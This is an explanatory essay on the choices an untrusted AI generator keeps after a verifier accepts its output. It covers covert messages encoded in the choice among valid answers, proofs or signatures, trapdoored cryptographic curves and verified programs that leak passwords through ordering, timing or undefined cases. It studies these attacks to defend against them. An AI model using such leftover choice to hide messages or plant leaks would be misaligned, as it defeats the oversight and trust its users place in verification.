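# What an untrusted AI can still choose after its output passes verification

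## What does a verifier check, and what does it leave open?

In mathematics and computing, verification means testing finished work against an exact statement of what it must satisfy. A proof checker tests whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. A program verifier tests whether a program meets a stated requirement, and a test bench does much the same for a physical part. Engineers and logicians built these procedures for work by human authors, but AI systems now write proofs and programs so long that nobody reads them, and the people who receive this work often have little reason to trust the system that wrote it.

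The generator is the system that produces the output, here an AI that its users do not trust. The verifier is the procedure that accepts or rejects the output, and the specification is the exact statement of the property that the verifier tests. The accepted set is all the outputs that the verifier would accept for a given task. It can be empty or have one member, but it usually has a great many. An unchecked property is any feature of an output that does not affect the verdict. The leftover choice is the generator's freedom to decide which member of the accepted set to return.

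Suppose the task is to find a whole number below 24 whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 24. The verifier squares the answer, divides by 24 and checks that the remainder is 1. The number 7 passes, since 49 is 2 × 24 + 1, and 9 fails, since 81 is 3 × 24 + 9. Eight answers pass, namely the numbers below 24 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3: 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, and the square of any number not divisible by 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so the squares of these eight leave remainder 1 when divided by 24. If a number is divisible by 2 or 3, so are its square and the remainder, which therefore cannot be 1.

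The verifier gives all eight answers the same verdict, so the generator can return any of them. Someone who receives 19 knows it is correct but can't tell why it was chosen over 5. Every accepted answer is odd, although the specification never mentions oddness. The answer's size and last digit are still open, as is whether it is prime (seven of the eight are; 1 is not). A generator biased towards large primes could return 23 every time without being rejected.

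### Cheap to check, costly to find

Verified output is appealing because checking a proof takes far less computation than searching for one. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) explain that the number of strings that could be a proof grows exponentially with length, yet a valid proof is easy to recognise. They point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. A commenter on Paul Christiano's 2010 essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* calculated that checking one proof of n bits takes about n steps, while trying all 2^n strings of that length takes about n × 2^n. For a 100-bit proof, that is 100 steps compared with more than 10^32.

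The gap between the work of finding a solution and the work of checking it is not guaranteed. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted, with a machine-checked proof, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, computed from the paper's own parameters that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so this algorithm does not change the gap in practice. The difficulty of checking also depends on the answer. A solution can be inspected directly, but a report that no solution exists gives a checker nothing to inspect unless the solver also writes out a certificate, a record of its reasoning. For this reason, Philipp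 (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build verified checkers for such certificates.

Where the gap holds, a user can accept work from a source they would not otherwise trust. Tegmark and Omohundro write that people can validate safety proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them", meaning whether or not the systems' aims match those of their users. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), a computer search for infinite algebraic counterexamples, works this way. Its search programs and heuristics are untrusted. They may miss a counterexample or write a file that the checker rejects, but they cannot get a false theorem past the checker.

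### What a proof checker does

Many of the recent examples use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, as the checker. An author writes a statement as a type, roughly a description of what would count as evidence for the statement, and writes a proof as an expression that must have that type. A small program, the kernel, checks each part of the expression against the typing rules, which encode the rules of logic. Faults outside the kernel, including in the automation that helps people find proofs, do not harm the result. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, if that automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. When the kernel accepts a proof, the user learns only that the statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses.

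On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the release consisted of 17 million lines of code, with no paper in English. The statement it proves is a short definition in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

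*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads to check the exported proof, a file of some 62 gigabytes, and another took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads. Compiling the source beforehand is slower, and took 52 hours on a 20-core machine in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026). As an example of the work needed to produce a proof, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to write 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved in the 1990s, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

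### How a verified output can fail its user

A user can accept a verified output and still come to grief, and the cause may lie in any of three places.

The checker itself may be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traces the acceptance to a missing check in the kernel's handling of one class of definitions, which let an author prove a contradiction. The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report.

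Lean now also ships with con-leche, a checker with a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a falsehood, provided the set theory behind that proof is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) still warns of possible bugs in the compiler and runtime underneath con-leche. As of December, Breitner, who supervised the checker's construction, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). So for proofs, at least, it is reasonable to assume the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an output that violates the specification, and to ask what can still go wrong.

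The specification may not match what its author meant. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) states, "The kernel only checks proofs, not statements." The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0.

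That slip does little damage, because no proof of a false statement will pass a sound checker. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is worse. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and by Xena's count, around 38 have Lean code that does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never claimed that it did). One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. But Szeider examined the Lean statement for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound.

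A tool called comparator prevents the generator from swapping in an easier theorem. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the user writes the statement in their own file, the generator submits a proof, and comparator confirms that the submitted theorem matches the user's statement exactly, including every definition it depends on. Comparator does not detect errors in the user's own statement.

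Even if the checker is sound and the specification is right, the generator still decides which acceptable output to return, and it may pick the one that best serves an aim the user does not share. This is adversarial selection. Christiano wrote in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that even a valid proof may carry something harmful, and a commenter described the danger as correct information with its "degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". A better checker does not remove this choice. For example, the Lean Language Reference recommends comparator for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. Comparator checks that the statements match, that every kernel in use accepts the proof, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, but it does not restrict which of the proofs meeting these conditions the generator returns.

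Any provable statement has infinitely many valid proofs, because an author can add unused steps without limit. Schiller gives a small example, a proof that establishes 2 = 2 and never uses it. The kernel accepts the proof with or without that step.

Unused material in a proof can be harmless. The Claude agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and, as The Next Web reports, used 29,500 of them. In the Riemann archive, Schiller traced a geometric condition defined simply as "true", a definition that a critic had taken for a fatal flaw. The proof passes a certificate for this condition from step to step. The audit found no step that takes the certificate apart, but it left open whether the proof could do without it. The theorem is equally valid in either case.

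### Why not put everything in the specification?

There is no sharp line between a wrong specification and a choice that the specification leaves open. A user who gets 19 and finds it inconveniently large could say that the specification should have asked for the smallest answer, leaving 1 as the only answer that passes. In principle, the user could have added any unchecked property that turns out to matter. A rough test is to imagine picking at random from the outputs that pass. If the user would probably be unhappy with that pick too, the specification is at fault. If a random pick would almost always have been acceptable but the AI's output was not, the problem came from the AI's choice.

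There are too many properties to add them all to the specification. A yes-or-no property divides the eight answers into those that have it and those that don't, and there are 2^8 = 256 ways to divide them. All but two of these leave the property open (the exceptions are when all eight answers have it and when none does). Specifying whether the answer must be prime settles very few of the other properties. A specification leaves nothing open only if it accepts a single output. Sometimes a rule such as "the smallest" can pick out that output without anyone knowing it in advance, but more often a user who could name the one output they wanted would not need the generator.

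Short of that, the user can list the properties that matter most. This helps, but the user has to think of them beforehand, and the generator can then look for gaps in the list. Some properties are also hard to state exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro, who want proofs of safety for powerful AI, set aside requirements like "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with better-defined ones, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that even in mathematics, resolving the ambiguities of ordinary prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. If they are right, no algorithm can turn what an author means into a formal statement in every case, though people do formalize individual statements correctly, including the Riemann Hypothesis.

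Adding to a specification also adds work, because a person has to read every definition it relies on and get it right. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The statement of another large theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, relies on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups.

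When a verifier checks a working system rather than a mathematical object, the specification describes a model of that system. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which concerns programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, assumes that its formal definitions match the real Ethereum. Tests support this assumption, "but no theorem can establish" it. The verifier can't check anything the model omits, however long the specification is.

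The generator can use the remaining choice in four ways. It can send hidden information. If it and some reader have agreed beforehand that 5 means yes and 7 means no, a correct answer to the remainder problem is also a message. It can cause side effects, as when a program does its stated job and something else besides. It can attach a misleading explanation to a true result. And it can control the user's options when the user may only accept or refuse what it proposes.

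## How much can a generator achieve by choosing among acceptable outputs?

A code in which 5 means yes and 7 means no uses only two of the eight answers to the remainder problem. If the generator and its reader use all eight, each answer can stand for a different string of three binary digits: 1 for 000, 5 for 001, 7 for 010, and so on up to 23 for 111. One correct answer then carries three bits, which is the maximum because eight answers can distinguish at most eight messages. In general, a choice among N acceptable outputs carries at most log2 N bits, where log2 N is the power of 2 that equals N (log2 8 is 3, because 2^3 = 8).

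Bits add up both across tasks and within a single output. If each of 100 problems has eight acceptable answers, the generator can choose among 8^100 combinations, which is 300 bits. If a proof relies on 20 lemmas (intermediate results) that don't depend on one another, the generator can arrange them in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, enough to carry 61 bits. It can also pad a proof indefinitely, so the number of bits a proof can carry is unlimited unless the user limits its length. In practice, the generator can choose only among the outputs it manages to find.

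A covert message encodes information in the choice of output, so it needs a receiver who knows the code. To everyone else, 19 is just a correct answer. Adversarial selection works without a receiver, as long as the acceptable outputs differ in some harmful respect. Suppose the user's software crashes on any number above 20. A random pick from the eight answers would crash it one time in eight, but a hostile generator can crash it every time by returning 23.

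### The odds of finding a rare flaw

Most harmful properties will be much rarer than one in eight. Let e be the fraction of acceptable outputs that have some flaw the verifier does not test for. A random acceptable output lacks the flaw with probability 1 − e. If the generator examines N acceptable candidates, independent of one another, the chance that all of them lack the flaw is (1 − e)^N. So the chance that at least one has it is

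1 − (1 − e)^N.

*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) applies this formula to the choice of cryptographic standards and approximates it by N × e, which is close when N × e is well below 1. Here N is the number of candidates the generator examines, which may be a tiny part of the accepted set.

If a flaw affects one output in a million, a generator that examines a thousand candidates has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. With 2^20 candidates, slightly over a million, the chance is about 65%, and with 2^23, or 8.4 million, it is over 99.9%. A flaw that is half as common takes twice as long to find, so a search through 2^k candidates can find flaws that affect roughly one output in 2^k.

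The formula holds only if the candidates are independent. If a million copies of a program differ only in their variable names, either all of them have a given security hole or none do, so the generator gains nothing by examining more than one. The generator must also be able to recognise the flaw, since otherwise it can do no better than choose at random. And it needs enough computing power to produce each candidate, check that it would pass the verifier and inspect it for the flaw. If only a fraction d of its attempts would pass, it needs about 1/(d × e) attempts to find one flawed output that passes.

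A generator that understands a flaw may also be able to build it in directly, and then the formula understates its chances. In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) did this with a prime number. Some widely used cryptography relies on a large public prime and is secure only while computing discrete logarithms with that prime takes too long. The calculation is much faster for a rare class of primes that come from pairs of unusually small polynomials. Fried and colleagues chose the polynomials first and computed a 1024-bit prime from them. The prime looks random and fits the recommended parameters, and detecting the trapdoor from the prime alone seems infeasible. Because they knew the polynomials, they could do the calculation in a little over two months on an academic cluster. They cite an estimate that doing it for an ordinary prime of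 that size would take special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

That flaw is real, although Fried and colleagues found no trapdoored prime in wide use and could hardly expect to find a well-hidden one. Their remedy is to insist on "verifiably random" primes, which are generated with a hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that makes a hash function produce a chosen output. Whoever picks the prime publishes the input, called the seed, so that anyone can repeat the computation. This stops a saboteur from starting with the flaw and working backwards, but not from trying one seed after another.

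### Elliptic curves chosen to look innocent

In *How to manipulate curve standards*, a mock manual for saboteurs, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) worked out how much such a search can achieve. An elliptic curve here is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two people who use the same curve can agree on a secret key over a public channel, and they usually take the curve from a published standard. The researchers imagine a standards body that secretly knows how to break a fraction e of the curves that pass every public security test, then count how many curves it could propose without arousing suspicion.

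The flaw was hypothetical. The authors used a harmless pattern in its place, the characters BADA55 in one of the curve's coefficients (written in base 16), and they do not claim that anyone has sabotaged a real standard.

How much choice the generator has depends on what the public requires before it accepts a curve. Bernstein and colleagues model five such requirements. The last column of the table shows the result of the selection formula for a flaw that affects one curve in a million.

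| What the public demands | Candidates left to the standards body | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The curve resists all published attacks | Over 2^200 for a 256-bit prime | Near certainty |
| Its coefficient is also the hash of a published seed | As many as the body can afford to try | Near certainty, given a few million acceptable curves |
| The seed also comes from a familiar constant, such as π | About 2^20 tried, over 2^30 possible | 65% with 2^20, near certainty with 2^30 |
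| The curve has the smallest coefficient that passes | 294,912 | About 26% |
| The curve is the fastest that passes | Fewer than 960 | Under 0.1% |

Some real standards meet only the weakest of these demands. China in 2010 and France in 2011 published curves without explaining where the numbers came from.

Other standards recommend hashed seeds, and in one of them the company Certicom assures readers that the parameters "cannot be predetermined". A group calling itself the BADA55 Research Team tested this by making about 250 "verifiably random" curves of its own, in roughly two days on 41 graphics cards. The three curves it displayed all pass the standard security tests and some stricter ones, and each has a coefficient that begins with BADA55EC, which happens by chance once in 2^32 curves, or about 4.3 billion. Anyone who hashes the published seed will get the right coefficient, but this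 confirms only the hash computation and doesn't show how many seeds the team threw away first.

The search took about as much computation as expected. About one curve in 2^15 passes the paper's tests and one in 2^32 has the pattern, so finding a curve that meets both conditions should take around 2^47 attempts. One of the three curves took just under seven hours to find on 41 cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second. In that time, the cards could try about 1.8 × 10^14 seeds, a little over 2^47.

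Distrust of unexplained seeds had already led Brainpool, a German consortium, to take the seeds in its 2005 standard from the digits of e, the base of natural logarithms (not the fraction e in the formula). Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", since nobody can rig the digits of e or π. But someone still has to decide which constant to use and what to do with it. Bernstein and colleagues combined 17 constants and their reciprocals with a few ways of cutting a string of bits out of each, 10 hash functions, 9 ways of attaching a counter, 6 input lengths, 2 byte orders and 8 ways of getting two coefficients from one seed. Each choice looks trivial, but together they give about 2^20 procedures, which the team searched in a few hours on a computer cluster. One procedure that starts from the cosine of 1 gives a curve with BADA55 in a coefficient, which has a probability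 of about 1 in 2^17. In the researchers' experience, people who see a single such procedure notice only a few of the ways it could have been different.

The public may not check whether a published procedure produces the published output. The BADA55 Research Team (2015) found that none of the standard Brainpool curves below 512 bits came from the procedure in the Brainpool standard, and apparently nobody had tried to reproduce them. A different procedure, published a few years after the standard, does generate the curves, so the mismatch looks like a mistake rather than deliberate manipulation.

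Taking the smallest coefficient that passes removes the hash function and the constant. But the result still depends on the prime, the form of the equation and the exact list of tests, and multiplying the defensible options gives 294,912 combinations. The demand for the fastest curve is much harder to get round, because a rival can time another curve and show that it is faster. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that fewer than 80 primes would survive such a contest, with 12 possible sets of security requirements for each. (Bernstein designed the best-known curve of this type, Curve25519.)

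This matters in practice because the elliptic curves that secure much of the web come from seeds that the US National Security Agency supplied in the late 1990s. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* offers a reward for the English sentences from which the seeds were apparently derived. The employee who chose the sentences recalled something like "Jerry deserves a raise" but could not reproduce the exact wording. Even so, Valsorda does not believe that the agency rigged the curves, and cites an argument by the cryptographers Koblitz and Menezes: an agency that can only try seeds needs a weakness common enough to turn up in its search. It is hard to believe that outside researchers would have missed such a large class of weak curves for 25 years.

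*Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* describes two weak classes of curves that researchers discovered in the mid-1990s and the years just after. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that one class contains fewer than one curve in 2^100 for a 224-bit prime, so nobody could have found such a curve by trying seeds. The "twist attack", which works against software that fails to check its inputs, is a more awkward precedent for Koblitz and Menezes. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that about one 256-bit curve in a hundred is open to a feasible version of it, and the main standards of the time did not require protection against it. Koblitz and Menezes's argument still makes a rigged seed unlikely, but it relies on decades of public research into one kind of mathematical object, and a program newly written by an AI has no such record.

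### Messages in valid signatures

The study of covert messages in valid outputs began with nuclear arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells a version in which there would be 100 missiles, and a sealed unit in every silo would report "missile" or "no missile". A Soviet-designed cryptographic module would sign each report so that the Soviets could be sure the Americans had not forged it.

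Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the Soviet module could hide a silo's location in the signature. The module is the generator here, and the Americans, who inspect each report before passing it on, are the verifier. The United States never used the scheme, which Simmons said was too expensive. Some of the history is uncertain, as a reader of ScienceBlogs doubts that the treaty reduced the number of Minuteman missiles.

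*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) illustrates the principle with a simple example. A sender appends 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts the result as a 64-bit block. The receiver can treat the zeros as evidence that the message is genuine, because a random block sent by a forger has only a 1 in 2^16 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros. An inspector between the sender and receiver can also decrypt the block, and sees only the expected message.

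Suppose the cipher lets two different blocks decrypt to each message. The inspector will accept either one, but a receiver who can tell them apart learns one extra bit from which one arrived. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that detecting it can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

The extra bit requires twice as many valid blocks, so a forger's chance doubles to 1 in 2^15. More generally, sending l covert bits requires 2^l valid blocks for each message and leaves only r − l of the r bits that protected against forgery. Four covert bits would raise the forger's chance from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 4,096.

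With some digital signatures the covert bits cost nothing. Simmons examined two schemes in which a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, another third protects it against forgery, and the rest does no work. The spare third exists because the signer picks a fresh random number for every signature, which gives each message an enormous number of valid signatures. A covert message can fill that third without making forgery by outsiders any easier. (Another mathematician, J. M. Pollard, broke one of the two schemes within a week or so of Simmons's talk. The other was ElGamal's.)

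In August 1991 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a standard derived from ElGamal's signature scheme. *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (Simmons 1994) describes a subliminal channel in the DSA that can use every bit of the signature not needed for security. But the receiver has to know the signer's secret key, and so could forge the signer's signature. Two other channels in the DSA avoid this problem, but they carry far less and require a great deal of computation from either the sender or the receiver. By 1998 Simmons put the potential subliminal capacity of the most popular signature schemes at a couple of hundred bits per signature, compared with a couple of bits when the subject began.

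### What the count misses

A couple of hundred bits is about 25 bytes, less than a line of text, but it would have been disastrous for the missile plan. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, since 2^10 is 1,024. If 100 of the silos held missiles, about 464 bits would reveal which ones, and three signatures could carry that many.

At the other extreme, the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines. If each line left the generator just one yes-or-no choice, such as between two names or two orderings of steps, the file could hold a hidden message of about two megabytes. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. The message does no harm unless someone can decode it and the generator knew something worth sending.

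The number of candidates is also a poor guide to how dangerous adversarial selection is. A hostile generator gains nothing from choosing among a million programs that differ only in layout, but two programs are enough if one of them does its job correctly and also leaks the user's password.

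## Why can a program proved correct still leak secrets?

A program can leak a password and still be formally correct, because a specification usually permits many behaviours and a correct program only has to stay within them. Refinement is the step from such a specification to a program with some of those behaviours. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a program as refining a specification if the program's set of behaviours is a subset of the specification's.

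Programmers need this freedom. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) describes a system that stores whole numbers and reports the largest. The specification keeps every number, but the program keeps only the largest so far. Users can't tell the difference, so the program is a valid refinement, and it needs far less memory.

Some properties carry over from the specification to every correct program. If the specification permits no behaviour that leaves a bank account overdrawn, no correct program can leave one overdrawn. The absence of overdrafts is a safety property, meaning one that rules out some bad event. Confidentiality need not carry over. Jeremy Jacob pointed this out in 1989, and the problem later became known as the refinement paradox. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) still calls the refinement of secure systems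 an "old difficult task".

### A malicious developer with a valid proof

The smallest example in Jaeger and Hardin's paper is an operation whose specification requires only that it return true or false. A program that always returns true meets this specification, but so does one that leaks a private key. The leaking program copies the key into a hidden variable when it starts. On each call, it returns true if the variable is even and false if it is odd, then halves the variable and drops any remainder. Each call reveals one binary digit of the key, starting with the last, so 256 calls reveal a 256-bit key.

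Jaeger and Hardin imagine a malicious developer who deliberately writes a program that leaks secrets while "delivering a mechanically checked proof of compliance". An untrusted AI that writes verified code could do the same.

Their more realistic example is a login manager, which holds a computer's account names and passwords. One operation lets anyone who has logged in list the accounts. The specification requires every account to appear exactly once but allows any order. The developer's version compares the administrator's password, treated as a number, with a guess the developer controls. It lists the accounts in ascending order if the password is below the guess and in descending order otherwise.

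With each call, the developer learns which side of the guess the password is on and can halve the remaining range. The 94 printable characters on a standard keyboard make about 6.1 × 10^15 eight-character passwords, so 53 calls are enough to find any one of them. This code uses only two of the possible orders for the accounts, but 20 accounts have enough orders for a single list to encode the whole password. Keeping the password in protected memory does not help, because the login manager has to read it to work.

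A specification may also leave the result undefined for some inputs. The function *head* returns the first item of a list, and an empty list has no first item. Jaeger and Hardin specify it in two ways for the proof assistant Coq. One version requires the caller to supply a proof that the list is not empty, while the other accepts an empty list but puts almost no restriction on the result. This difference disappears when Coq turns the function into an executable program, because Coq strips out the proofs. Under either specification, the developer can deliver code that returns a secret whenever someone gives it an empty list. (Chips can leak a key in a similar way, through outputs that their designers left unspecified.)

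The developer can also use undefined cases to take actions. Jaeger and Hardin specify a file system that lets users read files, but don't define what happens if the file is missing. In that case, the malicious version creates a new file, stores a confidential value in it and lets only an invented user read it. It also omits the new file from the system's count of files, which makes the file practically invisible. This breaks a rule that the count must always be right, but the proof only has to show that reading an existing file preserves the rule. Jaeger and Hardin recommend defining a response to every input, even if the response is to do nothing.

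### Why a check on each run misses the leak

That advice does not help with the true-or-false operation, because its specification already covers every case. Suppose the secret is a single bit. If the output depends on nothing else, there are four possible programs:

| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | Leaks the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | True | True | No |
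| Always false | False | False | No |
| Copy | False | True | Yes |
| Invert | True | False | Yes |

All four are correct. The copying program does exactly what the always-true program does when the secret is 1, and what the always-false program does when the secret is 0, so a verifier that examines one run at a time has no basis for rejecting it. The leak shows up only when you compare the two runs and see that the output changes with the secret.

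Clarkson and Schneider made this distinction precise. A trace property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if every run of the system belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs is one of those sets. Refinement can remove runs from a system. The remaining runs still satisfy any trace property the system satisfied before, but they may no longer satisfy a hyperproperty it satisfied.

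Hyperproperties can also express requirements other than secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service agreement that limits the mean response time over all runs to one second. A system that takes 0.2 seconds in one run and 1.4 seconds in another complies, because its mean is 0.8 seconds. If a refinement keeps only the slow run, the mean rises to 1.4 seconds and the system breaks the agreement.

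The best-known hyperproperty for protecting secrets is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users observe. Refinement preserves only some versions of it. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that if a set of runs satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every subset of it. One example is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an ordinary user at the start continue to look the same. Because a refined program's runs are a subset of the specification's, the program satisfies this requirement whenever the specification does.

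Generalised noninterference, a version for systems that may behave in more than one way, is not closed under subsets. For any two runs, it requires another run that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. The true-or-false specification satisfies this requirement because it permits all four combinations of secret and output. The copying program allows only two of them, so it violates the requirement.

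Jaeger and Hardin suggest that calling this a paradox may be an overstatement, since refinement was only meant to preserve what a specification says about results. Cock (2012) argues in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* that the specification was insecure from the start, because it permits a program that copies the secret, and that a good method should expose this. Part of the confusion is that "returns true or false" can mean either that the program tosses a coin or that the developer decides what it returns. Cock uses a logic that separates the two. If the specification requires a fair coin toss, a program that copies the secret is not a valid refinement.

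### Leaks that are not in the output

Even a comparison of runs misses a leak if it ignores something an observer can measure. Refinement normally considers only extensional properties, which concern a program's inputs and outputs. Intensional properties concern how the program gets its result, including its running time and memory use. Two sorting programs that return the same lists are extensionally equal even if one takes a thousand times as long.

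Cock measured how long a standard routine in the C language takes to compare a guess with a secret string. The time depends on how many characters match before the first difference. An attacker who can measure this precisely enough can work out a password one character at a time. For an eight-character password drawn from 94 possible characters, that takes at most 8 × 94 = 752 guesses, compared with 6.1 × 10^15 for trying every password.

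A proof can also fail to cover a brief intermediate state. Jaeger and Hardin use the B Method, a formal method in which developers prove each refinement step, to specify an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. In B, such a rule has to hold before and after each operation but not during it. Their malicious version of "open door 1" therefore passes, even though it also opens door 2, waits, and locks door 2 again before the operation ends.

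### Specifying every output

A complete specification determines every output. If the accounts had to appear in ascending order, for example, the developer could not hide information in their order. Requiring one particular output is a general way to restrict an untrusted generator, but Jaeger and Hardin consider it an impractical and indirect way to protect a secret. The B language cannot express the requirement that a specification be complete, and in general no algorithm can decide whether a specification is complete.

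Refinement can also bring the choice back when the developer decides how to represent the data. In one of Jaeger and Hardin's examples, the specification has only two values, true and false. The developer represents false by any even number and true by any odd number. The numbers 0, 2 and 4 then all mean false, so the choice among them can store hidden information. The developer's code uses that information to change the result of what looks like an ordinary Boolean function.

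A more direct approach is to specify what the output may depend on. Jaeger and Hardin rewrite the login manager so that the list must be a fixed function of the set of accounts. The password can then no longer affect the order. But the developer can still make the program wait 10 units of time if the password is below the guess and 20 if it is not. The program can also briefly put an encoded password in the output variable before replacing it with the correct list.

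### Proving that secrets make no difference

A verifier can check noninterference by running two copies of a program. It must prove that if both copies start with the same public data, they finish with the same public data, even if their secrets differ. The copying program fails this test because its output is false with secret 0 and true with secret 1. Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to any violation that a fixed number of runs can reveal. For example, if a system splits a secret into five shares and reveals one share per run, the verifier needs five copies to detect that the runs together reveal the whole secret.

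For a large system, it is easier to prove noninterference for a short specification and then use refinement to extend the result to the program. This works if the specification is deterministic, because then it leaves developers no visible choices to exploit. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) used this approach on a simplified model of SAFE, a computer design that attaches a security label to every piece of data. The model runs only one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time, and its version of noninterference still allows a program to leak information through whether it ever finishes.

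Programs with several threads are harder to protect, because the order in which the threads run can reveal a secret even if nobody has tampered with the code. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) demonstrates this with a stack, which returns the most recently added item first. Two threads add 0 and 1 to the stack, then each removes an item and stores it in a public variable. A third thread adds 2 and reads a secret bit. If every stack operation happens in a single step, no scheduler can guarantee that a given public variable will equal the secret.

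A published stack design refines this ideal stack but carries out each removal in several steps. A scheduler can pause both removals after each has recorded where its search will start, wait until the third thread has read the secret, and then choose which thread gets the 0 and which gets the 1. Attiya and Enea define a stricter form of refinement that preserves hyperproperties and so excludes the published design.

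*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2025) presents a refinement method for systems in which some information may flow between threads and some may not. Each program step must either change nothing that another thread can observe or correspond to a particular step of the specification, taken by the same thread. In one example, a program adds 1 to a message counter, checks whether the sender has permission, and subtracts the 1 if not. The subtraction restores the counter, but another thread could have read it in the meantime. Refinement methods designed for a single thread miss this leak.

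Sun and colleagues applied the method to the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, and found two covert channels already known from the single-core version. One arises because the system notifies a sender when the receiver's queue is full. The receiver can signal back by choosing when to remove messages, even if the policy allows information to flow only from sender to receiver. They removed this channel by having the system silently discard messages when the queue is full, which makes communication less reliable.

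The method does not cover timing. It also rejects any specification that lets an observer see different outcomes from the same starting point. This rules out a harmless program that prints true or false at random, because a program that prints a secret bit would meet the same specification. Sun and colleagues argue that the restriction is a minor limitation in practice, since developers have verified several real systems under it.

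### What the seL4 proof covers

One of these systems is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Its developers had already spent about 25 person-years proving that its C code does only what its specification allows. For the reasons above, that proof did not establish that the kernel keeps secrets.

*seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) added a proof of noninterference that covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. The proof assumes that every user program is malicious, that these programs work together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code. Unless the policy allows it, a program in one partition cannot learn what another partition contains through memory, processor registers or anything else in the kernel's specification.

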